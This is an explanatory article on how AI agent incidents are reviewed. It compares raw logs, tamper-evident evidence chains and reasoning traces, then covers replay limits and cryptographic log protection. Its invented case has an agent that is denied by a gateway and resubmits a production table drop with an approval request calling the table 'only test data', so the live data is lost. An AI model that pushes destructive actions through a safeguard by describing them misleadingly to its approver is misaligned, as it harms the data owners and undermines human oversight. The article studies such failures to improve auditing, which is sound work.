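# Raw Logs, Evidence Chains and Trace Visibility in the Review of AI Incidents

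## What a raw log, an evidence chain and a visible trace each record

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as file access, web requests or payments, over many steps. Its mistakes can delete files or move money, and a reviewer then has to work out what the agent did, what information it had, who authorised the action and, as far as possible, why it happened. The reviewer may be an engineer at the company that runs the agent, an outside investigator or a regulator. Reviewers cannot watch the event again, so they depend on whatever records the software kept during the run (one execution of the agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action).

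Governance of AI agents has lagged behind their use. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% reported a mature model for governing them.

Records of AI incidents come in three main kinds. A raw log lists events in time order, as the software emitted them, with no guarantee that the list is complete or unaltered. An evidence chain links its records to their sources and to one another, and protects them so that later changes can be detected. A visible trace lets a reviewer follow the agent's steps, or read the text the model generated before each one. The same run can produce all three, but a company can have a lot of one kind and none of the others.

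### How a run unfolds and what can record it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program called the harness runs the loop. It assembles the context from general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, messages about permissions and the working folder, and then the user's request. The harness sends this to the server that hosts the model. The server supplies the system message and decides the order of the opening items, so even at this stage the harness may not have an exact copy of what the model received.

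The model then generates reasoning and either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes the call, adds the result to the context under the same call identifier and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these cycles. When the context grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. The model then works from that list, so a reviewer who reads the full history sees material the model no longer had.

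Other steps happen around this loop. A policy gate can block a tool call, the agent can retry, a person can approve the second attempt, and the agent can hand part of the task to another agent. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) count approvals, delegations, tool calls, file operations and database queries as policy-relevant actions, roughly the actions that some rule might cover. They also find that existing tools rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs as distinct phases of a run.

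No single component can record all of this. The harness can record the context it sent, the tool calls and the results. The model provider's server handles the final prompt and the full reasoning. A database or payment service can record the command it executed, though often under a service account's name rather than the run's. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record denials and retries, and the approval system can record who clicked the button. If the agent delegates to another agent, that agent's harness may keep a separate log, and a reviewer needs a shared identifier to join the two logs.

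Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that most logging code sits inside the agent's own software. This code can record which agent and step an event belongs to, but it misses whatever happens outside that software. Some systems intercept traffic at the boundary, for example at the gateway or in the operating system. They capture more, but intercepted requests usually lack agent-level context, so someone has to work out afterwards which step each request came from. Few systems use both methods. The review also found that logs commonly contain inputs, outputs and timings, but much less consistently include the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under.

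### Two senses of "trace"

An execution trace records the steps of a run as spans, each covering one operation, with identifiers that show which step called which. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, one span represents one call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates while working towards an action. An execution trace can be complete without including this text, and the text alone doesn't establish whether the commands ran.

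Trace visibility is whether a particular reviewer can read a trace that exists. According to Bolin, the Codex harness on the user's machine, for example, receives a short summary of the model's reasoning and a block of encrypted content that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. For customers who have opted into Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so reading the reasoning trace after an incident would presumably require both the customer's saved copy and OpenAI's key.

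The vocabulary isn't standardised. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of a trial, including reasoning. hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) defines a trace as the record from a user's initial query to the final response, including messages, tool calls and retrieved data, and warns that vendors of monitoring tools define the word differently. Wang, Sun and colleagues use "agent logs" for much of what *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls "agent traces".

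A supplier that promises "full traces" might mean the model's reasoning and every document it read. It might also mean a tree of spans without any of the text, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend recording the model's name and token counts but make the messages given to the model an opt-in field.

### A deleted table, recorded three ways

The following case is invented. Dana, an engineer, asks an operations agent to clear old test data from a database. The agent reads a runbook (a page of operating instructions) that describes the table `customers_v2` as a copy for load tests. That was true once, but the company has since moved its live customers into the table. The agent tries to delete it, a gateway blocks the attempt, the agent tries again with a request for approval, an engineer called Lee approves, and the live table disappears. The raw logs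 of the systems involved contain these lines:

```
09:14:02 harness   run 88f2 started user=dana
09:14:06 docs      GET /runbooks/db-cleanup 200
09:14:09 db-prod   list_tables ok rows=41 user=svc-ops
09:14:15 harness   model call ok tokens_in=8954 tokens_out=141
09:14:16 gateway   sql.execute DENIED
09:14:24 gateway   sql.execute PENDING
09:16:47 approvals request 5521 GRANTED by=lee
09:16:48 db-prod   DROP TABLE customers_v2 ok user=svc-ops
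```

A reviewer can tell from these lines that the table was deleted at 09:16:48, a second after Lee granted something. But Nian and colleagues model each step of a run as a type, an input, an output, a time and a context (such as who called it and whether anyone had approved it), and most of these lines have little beyond a type and a time. The denied statement is missing, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent resubmitted the same command or rewrote it to get past the gateway. No identifier connects request 5521 to the deletion. The log includes the runbook's address but not its text, so if someone has corrected the page since, the version that the agent read may be gone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* calls this condition "audit opacity", meaning that the logs exist but are unstructured, incomplete and scattered, and nothing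 guarantees that they are unaltered.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an event format with fields for the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, the execution, the effects, and the provenance (recorded origin) of the context, the code and any delegation. An evidence chain of the same run, loosely following that format, might look like this:

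| Record | Contents | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| E1 Instruction | Dana's request, word for word | – |
| E2 Context | The runbook text given to the model, last edited 14 months earlier | E1 |
| E3 Context | The table listing given to the model; `customers_v2` shows a write one minute before | E1 |
| E4 Proposed action | `DROP TABLE customers_v2`, in production | E2, E3 |
| E5 Policy check | Denied under rule DB-7, version 4: dropping a production table needs a named approver | E4 |
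| E6 Retry | The same statement, with an approval request | E4, E5 |
| E7 Approval | Lee approves; the request on screen read "Remove old test table customers_v2" | E6 |
| E8 Execution and effect | Statement executed; the database confirms that the table is gone | E6, E7 |

Each record would also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous record, to make later edits detectable.

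The reviewer can now see, mainly from the links, that the retry was the same command sent through the proper channel, and that Lee approved that exact command based on a false description. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the agent's own notes cite "source 3", a reviewer needs a binding, which is a recorded link from that label to the exact record it names. E8 also has to come from the database, not from the agent's closing message. Anthropic's guidance makes the same distinction with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may announce a booking at the end of its transcript when no reservation exists.

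The reasoning trace is a passage of text, again invented:

> The runbook lists customers_v2 as a copy made for load tests, so it counts as old test data. I'll drop it. […] The drop was denied because production tables need an approver. This is only test data, so I'll ask for approval and describe it that way.

This reads like an honest mistake, an impression neither of the other records could have given. But the passage doesn't mention the table listing, which showed a write one minute earlier. The model may have overlooked the listing, or it may have taken the recent write into account without mentioning it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts the links in a record by how they came about. The runbook's presence in the context is an instrumented link, because the harness emitted it. The claim that the runbook caused the deletion is an inferred link, and testing it would mean something like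 rerunning the task without the runbook. The model's statement that it relied on the runbook is a declared link, which is the weakest kind because a reasoning trace is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the action.

### What a reviewer can answer from each record

| Question | Raw log | Evidence chain | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Partly: the deletion, but not the denied command | Yes, for every step that reached the recorder | Only the model's account |
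| What did the agent see? | No: an address and a row count | Yes, because E2 and E3 preserve the text | Partly: the runbook, not the listing |
| What rule applied? | No | Yes: DB-7, version 4 | A paraphrase |
| Who authorised it? | A name, with no link to the command | Yes, and what the approver read | No |
| Why did the agent act? | No | No, though it narrows the possibilities | A stated reason, which may not be the real one |
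| Can the record be trusted? | Only as far as whoever keeps it | Edits show; omissions may not | Depends on who stored it, and the text may be unfaithful |

The evidence chain does well in this table partly because the example includes E2 and E3, which amount to a context snapshot, a stored copy of everything the model had when it chose the action. If the chain kept only fingerprints of those documents, the reviewer would have to find the originals. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, so their recorder protects the events that reach it but gives no assurance about events that don't. They also deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, because it varies between providers, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be covered by a contract that forbids customers to log it. A chain built to their design would have only the circumstances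 in the "why" row.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, which are easy to confuse. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can tell whether the rules were followed and, if not, who or what is answerable. Auditability, which they break down into five conditions, means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing means reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

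In the deleted-table case, an auditor would follow the evidence chain from E8 back to E1 and find that the agent complied with rule DB-7, which might surprise Dana's managers. The rule requires a named approver and the run had one, but the customers' data was still lost. People would then argue instead about the responsibility of those who left the runbook out of date and of whoever designed an approval screen that displayed the agent's own description of the table, and about whether Lee should have checked. The evidence chain would at least let them argue from the same facts, whereas with only the raw log they would still be disputing whether Lee approved that command.

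Monitoring and debugging use many of the same records as incident review, but they can work with much weaker ones. Monitoring means watching a live system for signs of trouble, and debugging means finding a fault in order to fix it. An engineer who suspects the runbook can correct it, rerun the task on a copy of the database, and try another explanation if the agent still misbehaves. A reviewer who has to decide whether Lee authorised the deletion cannot run such a test. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that current monitoring tools are designed for editable internal logs that the same party produces and reads. That design is reasonable for a team fixing its own software, but poorly suited to a review of the company that kept the logs.

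## The case for logging everything and reconstructing later

An engineer designing a log has to guess what a future reviewer will ask. In the deleted-table case, the most awkward fact was that `customers_v2` had received a write a minute before the agent looked at it, and only the result of a routine table listing showed this. An engineer who planned to keep only actions, policy checks and approvals would probably have dropped the listing as noise. People who favour logging everything argue from cases like this, because a team can discard or reorganise records later but can't recover text that nobody kept.

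It is harder to guess which records will matter later with agents than with most software. *Taxi* (2026), which describes a system for searching agent runs, lists problems that never raise an error, such as an agent that exceeds its task or an unnecessary step that recurs across thousands of runs. The cause can also come long before the effect. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of a stale memory record at step 3 leading to a failure at step 18. At step 3, nobody would have had a reason to mark that record as worth keeping.

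Recording also adds little delay. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) measured 23 microseconds of overhead for each recorded step, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Storage is a greater burden. *The Evidence Locker Your Agent Doesn't Keep*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, estimates that a system making a million decisions a month would accumulate terabytes of evidence. Storing that much would be a real expense, though probably a small one next to the cost of the model calls.

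Reviewers can now search logs that are too numerous to read, which weakens the traditional objection that nobody would read them all. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' sessions on GitHub, contains more than 28 million tool calls, too many for any team of people to get through. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes how to narrow down such a large collection with simple counts and searches for strings like "permission denied", and then with language models that look for patterns with no fixed wording. *Taxi* goes further and lets users ask arbitrarily complex questions about a whole collection of runs. Models that read logs make mistakes, but unlike a fixed schema, they let reviewers search a large archive for answers to questions that its designers never thought of.

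### Log records, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

A log record is a timestamped entry about one event, whereas a span has a start, an end, a parent and a set of structured tags. Distributed tracing joins the spans of separate programs. The first program to handle a request creates a trace identifier and attaches both that and its own span's identifier to every request it sends onward. The next program copies the trace identifier into its own span and records the sender's span as the parent. A collector later gathers the spans and rebuilds the tree.

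If the systems in the deleted-table case had done this, both attempts, Lee's approval and the deletion would share one identifier, and a reviewer could connect request 5521 to the command. But every program has to pass the identifier on. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that an agent and the server behind its tool can both produce spans that are not linked, because the identifier was never passed between them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system with this gap. Its five agents all use tracing software built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to a separate log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow one request.

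Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, the span for a model call includes by default the model's name, the provider, token counts, settings such as temperature, and the reason generation stopped. OpenTelemetry also has a field for the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning, so a trace can show that the model reasoned at length without including the reasoning itself. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in. So are the arguments and result of a tool call, whose span by default includes the tool's name and the call's identifier. With these defaults, the trace at Dana's company would list `sql.execute` twice but would not include the SQL statement.

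OpenTelemetry justifies the default by citing the size and sensitivity of the text, the cost of storing it, and the need for separate access rules for users' data. It recommends that production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data store the content elsewhere and put a reference on the span, but the same page lists a common format for those references as a "TODO". The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Existing software is supposed to keep using the older conventions until someone opts in to the new ones, so two programs in the same run may use different field names.

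A team that opts in can keep everything. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared several existing agent trace formats and found none with the structured content needed to resend the original requests. The paper therefore released 10,056 sessions, with 241,674 model calls, in which each OpenTelemetry span contains the complete messages, tool definitions and request parameters.

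Most of these tools grew out of monitoring. The original AgentOps taxonomy, as *AgentTrace* (2026) describes it, sorted an agent's work into a hierarchy of spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) compared commercial and open-source tools by whether they collected metrics (such as cost and performance), logs and traces. Most of them combined tracing with evaluation and prompt optimisation, which help a team improve its own product. A successor survey, *Agent System Operations* (2026), found that the tools were still largely designed for monitoring. It proposes adding checkpoints, such as the revisions of a code repository, and data from inside the model, which a company can collect only if it hosts the model itself.

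### How a detailed log still loses what the model saw

Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, and the software commonly decides which to keep when a span begins. According to OpenTelemetry, the attributes that should be available at that point include the operation, the model and the server's address, but none of the listed attributes indicates that a run will end badly. A service can instead wait until the run finishes and keep every trace that contains an error, a denial or a deletion, though this misses failures that raise no error. OpenTelemetry also offers a hook that uploads the full content whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

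Truncation is harder to notice because the record still exists. The conventions allow software to shorten messages, and monitoring services limit field size. If the harness had cut the table listing after 20 of its 41 rows, a reviewer might have seen no recent write and concluded that the agent had no warning. Logging software should at least mark where it cuts text, and the full text can go to external storage, where the monitoring service's size limits don't apply.

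The tianpan.co post is most persuasive about a different problem. Many logs store pointers to things that later change. A system may assemble its prompt from a template and a few feature flags (switches that turn parts of a product on or off) but log only the template's name. If someone later edits the template, the name then points to different text. A retrieval system, which splits documents into chunks and finds the ones relevant to a query, may likewise log only each chunk's identifier and relevance score, a saving the post puts at a factor of fifty. After the company reindexes its documents, the identifiers may lead to different text or to nothing. An investigator can repeat the search, but the result comes from today's index. Even OpenTelemetry's minimum for a retrieved document is an identifier and a score.

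In reply, the post recommends storing a context snapshot for each decision worth preserving. The snapshot contains the assembled prompt, the retrieved text, the tool responses as the agent received them, the model's version and the value of every flag. The post also recommends filing this content under its hash, the short fingerprint that the evidence chain used to expose later edits. When the agent reads the runbook, the harness hashes the text, saves it under that hash if no copy exists yet, and writes the hash into the trace. A thousand runs that read the same runbook share one copy. If someone corrects the page, the new text gets a new hash and the old copy stays in place, so a reviewer can retrieve the version the agent read and recompute the hash to confirm it.

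The answer is sound, although the post relies on scenarios and offers no measurements. SC Media's guide for incident responders lists six things to collect, and these similarly include the prompt and context, the action log and a configuration snapshot. When the model sits behind a provider's API, the snapshot can still be incomplete, because it covers the request that the harness sent and the provider's server may add its own system message, as with Codex.

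Logging everything doesn't help a later reconstruction if the logs have already been deleted. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a hosted-agent platform, Agentverse, whose log covers only a rolling window and has no searchable history. The tianpan.co post suggests letting routine traces expire after about thirty days and keeping the records of serious incidents indefinitely. That works if someone recognises the incident within thirty days. It also requires a person or a rule to guess early which runs matter, which logging everything was supposed to avoid. Keeping everything for years avoids the guess but takes more storage and increases the risk to privacy.

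Separate logs are hard to combine correctly even when each is complete. In tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a user asks an agent to send a quarterly report to the chief financial officer. The chat log, the agent's log, the email tool's log and the email provider's log each use their own identifier, and the timestamps in the first two differ by several hundred milliseconds. Engineers have to match the entries by user and approximate time, and they can get the match wrong without anyone noticing. In the deleted-table case, Lee's approval precedes the deletion by one second. If the approval system's clock ran two seconds slow, the approval came after the deletion, which would reverse the finding about authorisation.

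Synchronised clocks help establish the order of steps, but a shared identifier helps more. The post proposes creating one transaction identifier when the user acts and writing it into every log, so that the order comes from recorded links. If an outside email provider refuses to carry a customer's identifier, the tool can join the two logs at that point by saving the message number that the provider returns next to its own identifier.

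### OpenAI's missing audit events

These remedies assume that the log is receiving events. In February 2026, OpenAI found that part of its audit log was not receiving them. The log lets customers of its API platform see administrative changes, such as who created an API key or removed a user. In November 2025, OpenAI had split a large service into smaller ones, and one of the new services dropped audit events because it lacked a setting needed to publish them. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events.

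Customers noticed the gap, and OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February and deployed a fix a little over two hours later. But the gap went back to the migration and affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys, service accounts, projects and users. Engineers asked Microsoft Azure for detailed database change histories, but these were unavailable, and OpenAI's internal copies didn't cover every change. The engineers rebuilt what they could from other data.

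The rebuilt entries have no actor field. The user or key behind each change, the IP address and the browser details were recorded nowhere else, and OpenAI describes them as lost. For six types of update, only the latest change to each item could be recovered. A customer investigating a stolen key from that period might be able to find out that it was created, but not who created it.

Supporters of logging everything can fairly point out that the partial recovery depended on data OpenAI had kept for other purposes. More copies would have allowed a fuller recovery, and OpenAI has since begun adding the actor to its database objects as a second source. It has also added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event. But the incident weakens the case for reconstructing later, because the missing field recorded who was responsible and no other record could supply it.

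Smaller faults of this kind are probably common. *AgentLogs* has no model name for 25.3% of its sessions. The logs analysed in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had never set one. The same software had rewritten the logs of cases where the agent's decision varied between runs, replacing the tool outputs with empty lists, and those are the cases a reviewer would most want to examine. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) uses the term "capture fidelity" for whether a record preserves what actually ran, and treats it as something to measure separately.

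### Whether a logged run can be replayed

If a log has everything the model received, a reviewer might hope to reproduce the model's choice by running it again. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text.

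Hosted models often produce different text from the same input because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't control. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice.

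In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of this explanation. The lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

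That fix slows inference. On a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, and *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when one request in a batch needed a repeatable answer. A reviewer can't reproduce the original call by switching the fix on afterwards, because it would have to have been on during that call too.

The problem persists in more recent models. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, wrote 70 prompts, each asking whether the documents for one medical device satisfied one requirement. He sent each prompt unchanged to 14 commercial deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times a day for two days. All 14 deployments varied in some of their output, and 12 changed at least one verdict. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's API, changed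 its verdict on six of the 70 prompts, and Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's, changed its verdict on 11. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. An open model on Suzuki's own hardware gave byte-identical answers to every repeat of a prompt over 700 calls. Suzuki works for a company and built that local system himself, so an independent repetition would be useful, but his measurements of the commercial models don't depend on the local system.

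Even so, a rerun of a short task may well match the original, but a reviewer can't assume it will. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at temperature zero followed the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each of 20 questions. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences per question.

An agent can also reach the same outcome by different steps. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases. On one set of data-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one recorded a call to escalate the case to a person. If Dana's team reran the cleanup task and the table disappeared again, they still wouldn't know whether the agent had taken the same steps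 as before.

Software can avoid the problem by not calling the model. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle records what crosses each unpredictable boundary of a run, including the model's answers, and plays those answers back. Full playback made no model calls and gave identical results all 20 times. An engineer can also play back some parts and run others live with new code. For the deleted table, the engineer could send the recorded tool call to a redesigned gateway and check whether it stops the deletion. The test covered six recorded failures with simulated models, so it is better evidence that the method works than of how well it would handle a large production system.

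A reviewer can't learn from playback whether the model would have acted differently with a corrected runbook, because the model gave the recorded answer using the old one. To find out, the reviewer has to rerun the model many times, and the result is a rate. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often the replayed action matches the original and does not claim to reproduce the run.

The agent's environment can also behave differently between runs when the model plays no part. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agents' saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs passed their checks on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed. Most of that gap came from the printed output. When they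 compared only the database and the test results, the gap shrank to four cases, with one more uncertain. In one pair of runs, the same API call returned matching responses but had different effects on the database rows, which a log of calls and responses would not have shown.

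## The case for records built as evidence

Suppose the customers whose data disappeared with `customers_v2` sue Dana's company. Lee remembers an approval screen that described the table as old test data. The company produces an export from its approval system in which the same request reads "Drop production table customers_v2". That wording would shift much of the blame onto Lee. Lee's lawyer replies that the company's administrators can edit the approval system's database and have a motive to do so. The export might be accurate, but nobody can show that it is, and keeping more logs that the administrators could edit wouldn't have helped.

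People who want agent records built as evidence have disputes like this in mind. At least one party may have a reason to falsify the logs, so the reviewer needs to establish where each record came from, what it depends on and whether anyone has changed it.

The company can't add this protection once the dispute has begun. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log after an incident protects it only from then on, so somebody may already have altered it.

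### Chain of custody

In digital forensics, the chain of custody is the documented history of a piece of evidence from the moment someone collects it. An examiner who seizes a laptop typically connects its disk through a device that blocks writing, makes a bit-for-bit copy, and hashes both the disk and the copy. The examiner then seals the original and works on the copy. Everyone who later takes charge of the evidence signs a form with the date and the reason. Months afterwards, an expert for the other side can hash the copy again and compare the result with the value on the form.

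For the approval system's log, the equivalent would be a record of who exported it, the query and date range they used, a hash of the exported file, and a list of everyone who has held the file since. A raw log shows what the systems did, but not who has handled the log. With custody notes, Lee's lawyer would know whom to question and could rule out changes made after the export.

A custody form covers a log only from the time it is collected, though. If the company exported the log three weeks after the deletion, the form would cover none of those three weeks. Tamper-evident logging tries to close that gap by starting the custody record when the software writes each event. It replaces signatures on a form with calculations that an outsider can check.

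### Content hashes and the hash chain

SHA-256, the hash function H that several of the agent designs use, turns any input into a 32-byte value. The same input always gives the same value, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

The input has to match byte for byte, but software can write the same record in several equivalent ways, for instance with its fields in a different order, and each version has a different hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agents' logs, therefore requires one canonical form of JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format instead, because programs can differ in how they write numbers and some characters in JSON.

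A hash stored next to its record gives little protection, since anyone who edits the record can compute a new hash. A reviewer also can't tell if someone has removed a record and its hash together. A hash chain deals with part of this by feeding each hash into the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table below uses three records from the deleted-table case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Someone at the company later changes "Remove old test table customers_v2" to "Drop production table customers_v2" in the second record.

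| Record | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| r(1): the gateway denies the command | H(h(0), r(1)) = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| r(2): Lee approves the text on the screen | H(h(1), r(2)) = b904 | 51aa |
| r(3): the database confirms the deletion | H(h(2), r(3)) = 2fd8 | e63b |

A reviewer who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at r(2). The forger could replace the stored b904 with 51aa, but would then also have to replace the third hash, 2fd8, because it was computed from b904. A computer can make these replacements almost instantly for three records and fairly quickly for a million, and the resulting chain has no mismatches. To catch the change, a reviewer needs an old copy of the last hash, 2fd8, from somewhere the forger couldn't reach. The chain therefore still requires safe storage, but only for one short value instead of the whole log.

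*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test of its checks on a chain of records. The checks caught a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. They missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If someone deletes the third of three records and its hash, the remaining two still form a valid chain.

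Sharif's draft asks for a closing record that includes the number of records in the session. An agent that crashes leaves no closing record, so the draft suggests that monitoring software should then add a substitute marked as crash recovery. Someone who deleted the last ten records, including the closing one, could try to pass the gap off as a crash.

A chain also cannot expose a record that was false from the start. If the approval system had stored the wrong screen text at 09:16, the chain would preserve that text, and it would show no break if the gateway had never reported its first denial.

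### Keys that the logging machine forgets

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later capture. The method relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a value computed from a message and a secret key, to prevent the attacker from recomputing the earlier part of the log. Nobody can produce or check a MAC without the key.

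The key changes with every entry. The patent *Event auditing system* describes how each entry's key k(i) and check value v(i) come from the previous ones. In simplified form:

k(i) = H(k(i−1))

v(i) = MAC(k(i); v(i−1), r(i))

The logging machine deletes each key after using it, while a trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first one. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can derive every later key, but can't run H backwards to get the key for entry 500. The intruder can write anything from entry 501 onwards, but a reviewer with the first key will notice if they change an earlier entry. If they cut the log back to entry 300, they can't continue it from there, because they don't have the key for entry 301. The method also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

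This would suit a case where an agent breaks into the machine that keeps its own log. It wouldn't settle the dispute between Lee and the company, because a company that holds the first key can derive all the others and rewrite the log from the beginning. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey cautions that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

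### Merkle trees and the dishonest log keeper

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses the harder case in which nobody trusts the party that keeps the log. Several clients send events to this logger, and auditors check its behavior by requiring it to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version it showed earlier.

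These proofs are slow with a plain hash chain. To connect the first record to the latest hash, a reviewer has to recompute every step in between, or about a million hashes for a log of a million records.

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes those four values in pairs, and then hashes the two results together to get a single value, called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log keeper supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The reviewer hashes record 3, hashes the result together with the hash of record 4, hashes that together with the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and compares the final value with the root.

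The proof for four records therefore needs two supplied hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record in a log of n records needs log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record in a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The reviewer doesn't have to see the other records, which helps when they contain other people's data.

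Crosby and Wallach's version, called a history tree, could add more than 1,750 events and answer more than 8,000 audits a second, according to their conference slides. Speed was therefore already a weak objection in 2009. A greater difficulty is that somebody has to ask for the proofs. The log keeper can drop an event without being caught if no auditor ever asks about it or compares an old root with a new one.

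The slides also list the clients as trusted, so a false event from a client would still get a valid proof. An auditor can use 20 hashes to prove that a record is in the log, but hashes cannot prove that every event was logged.

### Signatures and who holds the key

Only the holder of a private key can create a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An outside reviewer can therefore verify a signed log without being able to falsify it. A message authentication code (MAC) doesn't allow this, because anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one.

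Signatures could settle the dispute over Lee's screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval record include a signature binding the approver's identity to the specific action, where many systems would store only a name. If Lee's device had signed the text on the screen together with the command, the company couldn't have changed the wording later without Lee's key. This works only if the signature covers the text that Lee saw.

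If the company holds all the keys, signatures help much less. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log on four levels:

- Level 0 has no protection.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- Level 2 links the entries with a hash chain.
- Level 3 adds signatures, so that a third party can check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

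This order is a better guide to how well a log resists tampering by an outside intruder than by a dishonest company. If Dana's company holds the signing key, it can change r(2), recompute the chain and re-sign the log, which will still count as level 3. The company might find it harder to falsify a level 1 log on write-once storage that an outside firm controls.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

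To make a rewritten chain detectable, the company can give the latest hash, or the latest Merkle root, to someone it doesn't control. This is called anchoring. The recipient could be a timestamping service, a public log, a blockchain or the other party's lawyer, and doesn't need to see the log. If the company later rewrites the log, the new chain will end in a different hash from the one the recipient holds.

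Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches, computes a Merkle root for each batch, and hashes that root with the previous batch's value so that a reviewer can also detect a missing batch. It then publishes the result on a blockchain. They tested what each layer adds by attacking a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
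|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two reviewers different versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that changes were detected at nine of the ten positions. The missed position was always the last event, because each record contains the hash of the one before it and no later record contains the last one's hash. These figures confirm that the code works as the mathematics predicts, but they don't estimate how often real forgers would be caught. The Merkle column also assumes that the forger leaves the stored root alone. Someone who controlled the recorder could recompute the root too, and then only the anchored copy would expose the change.

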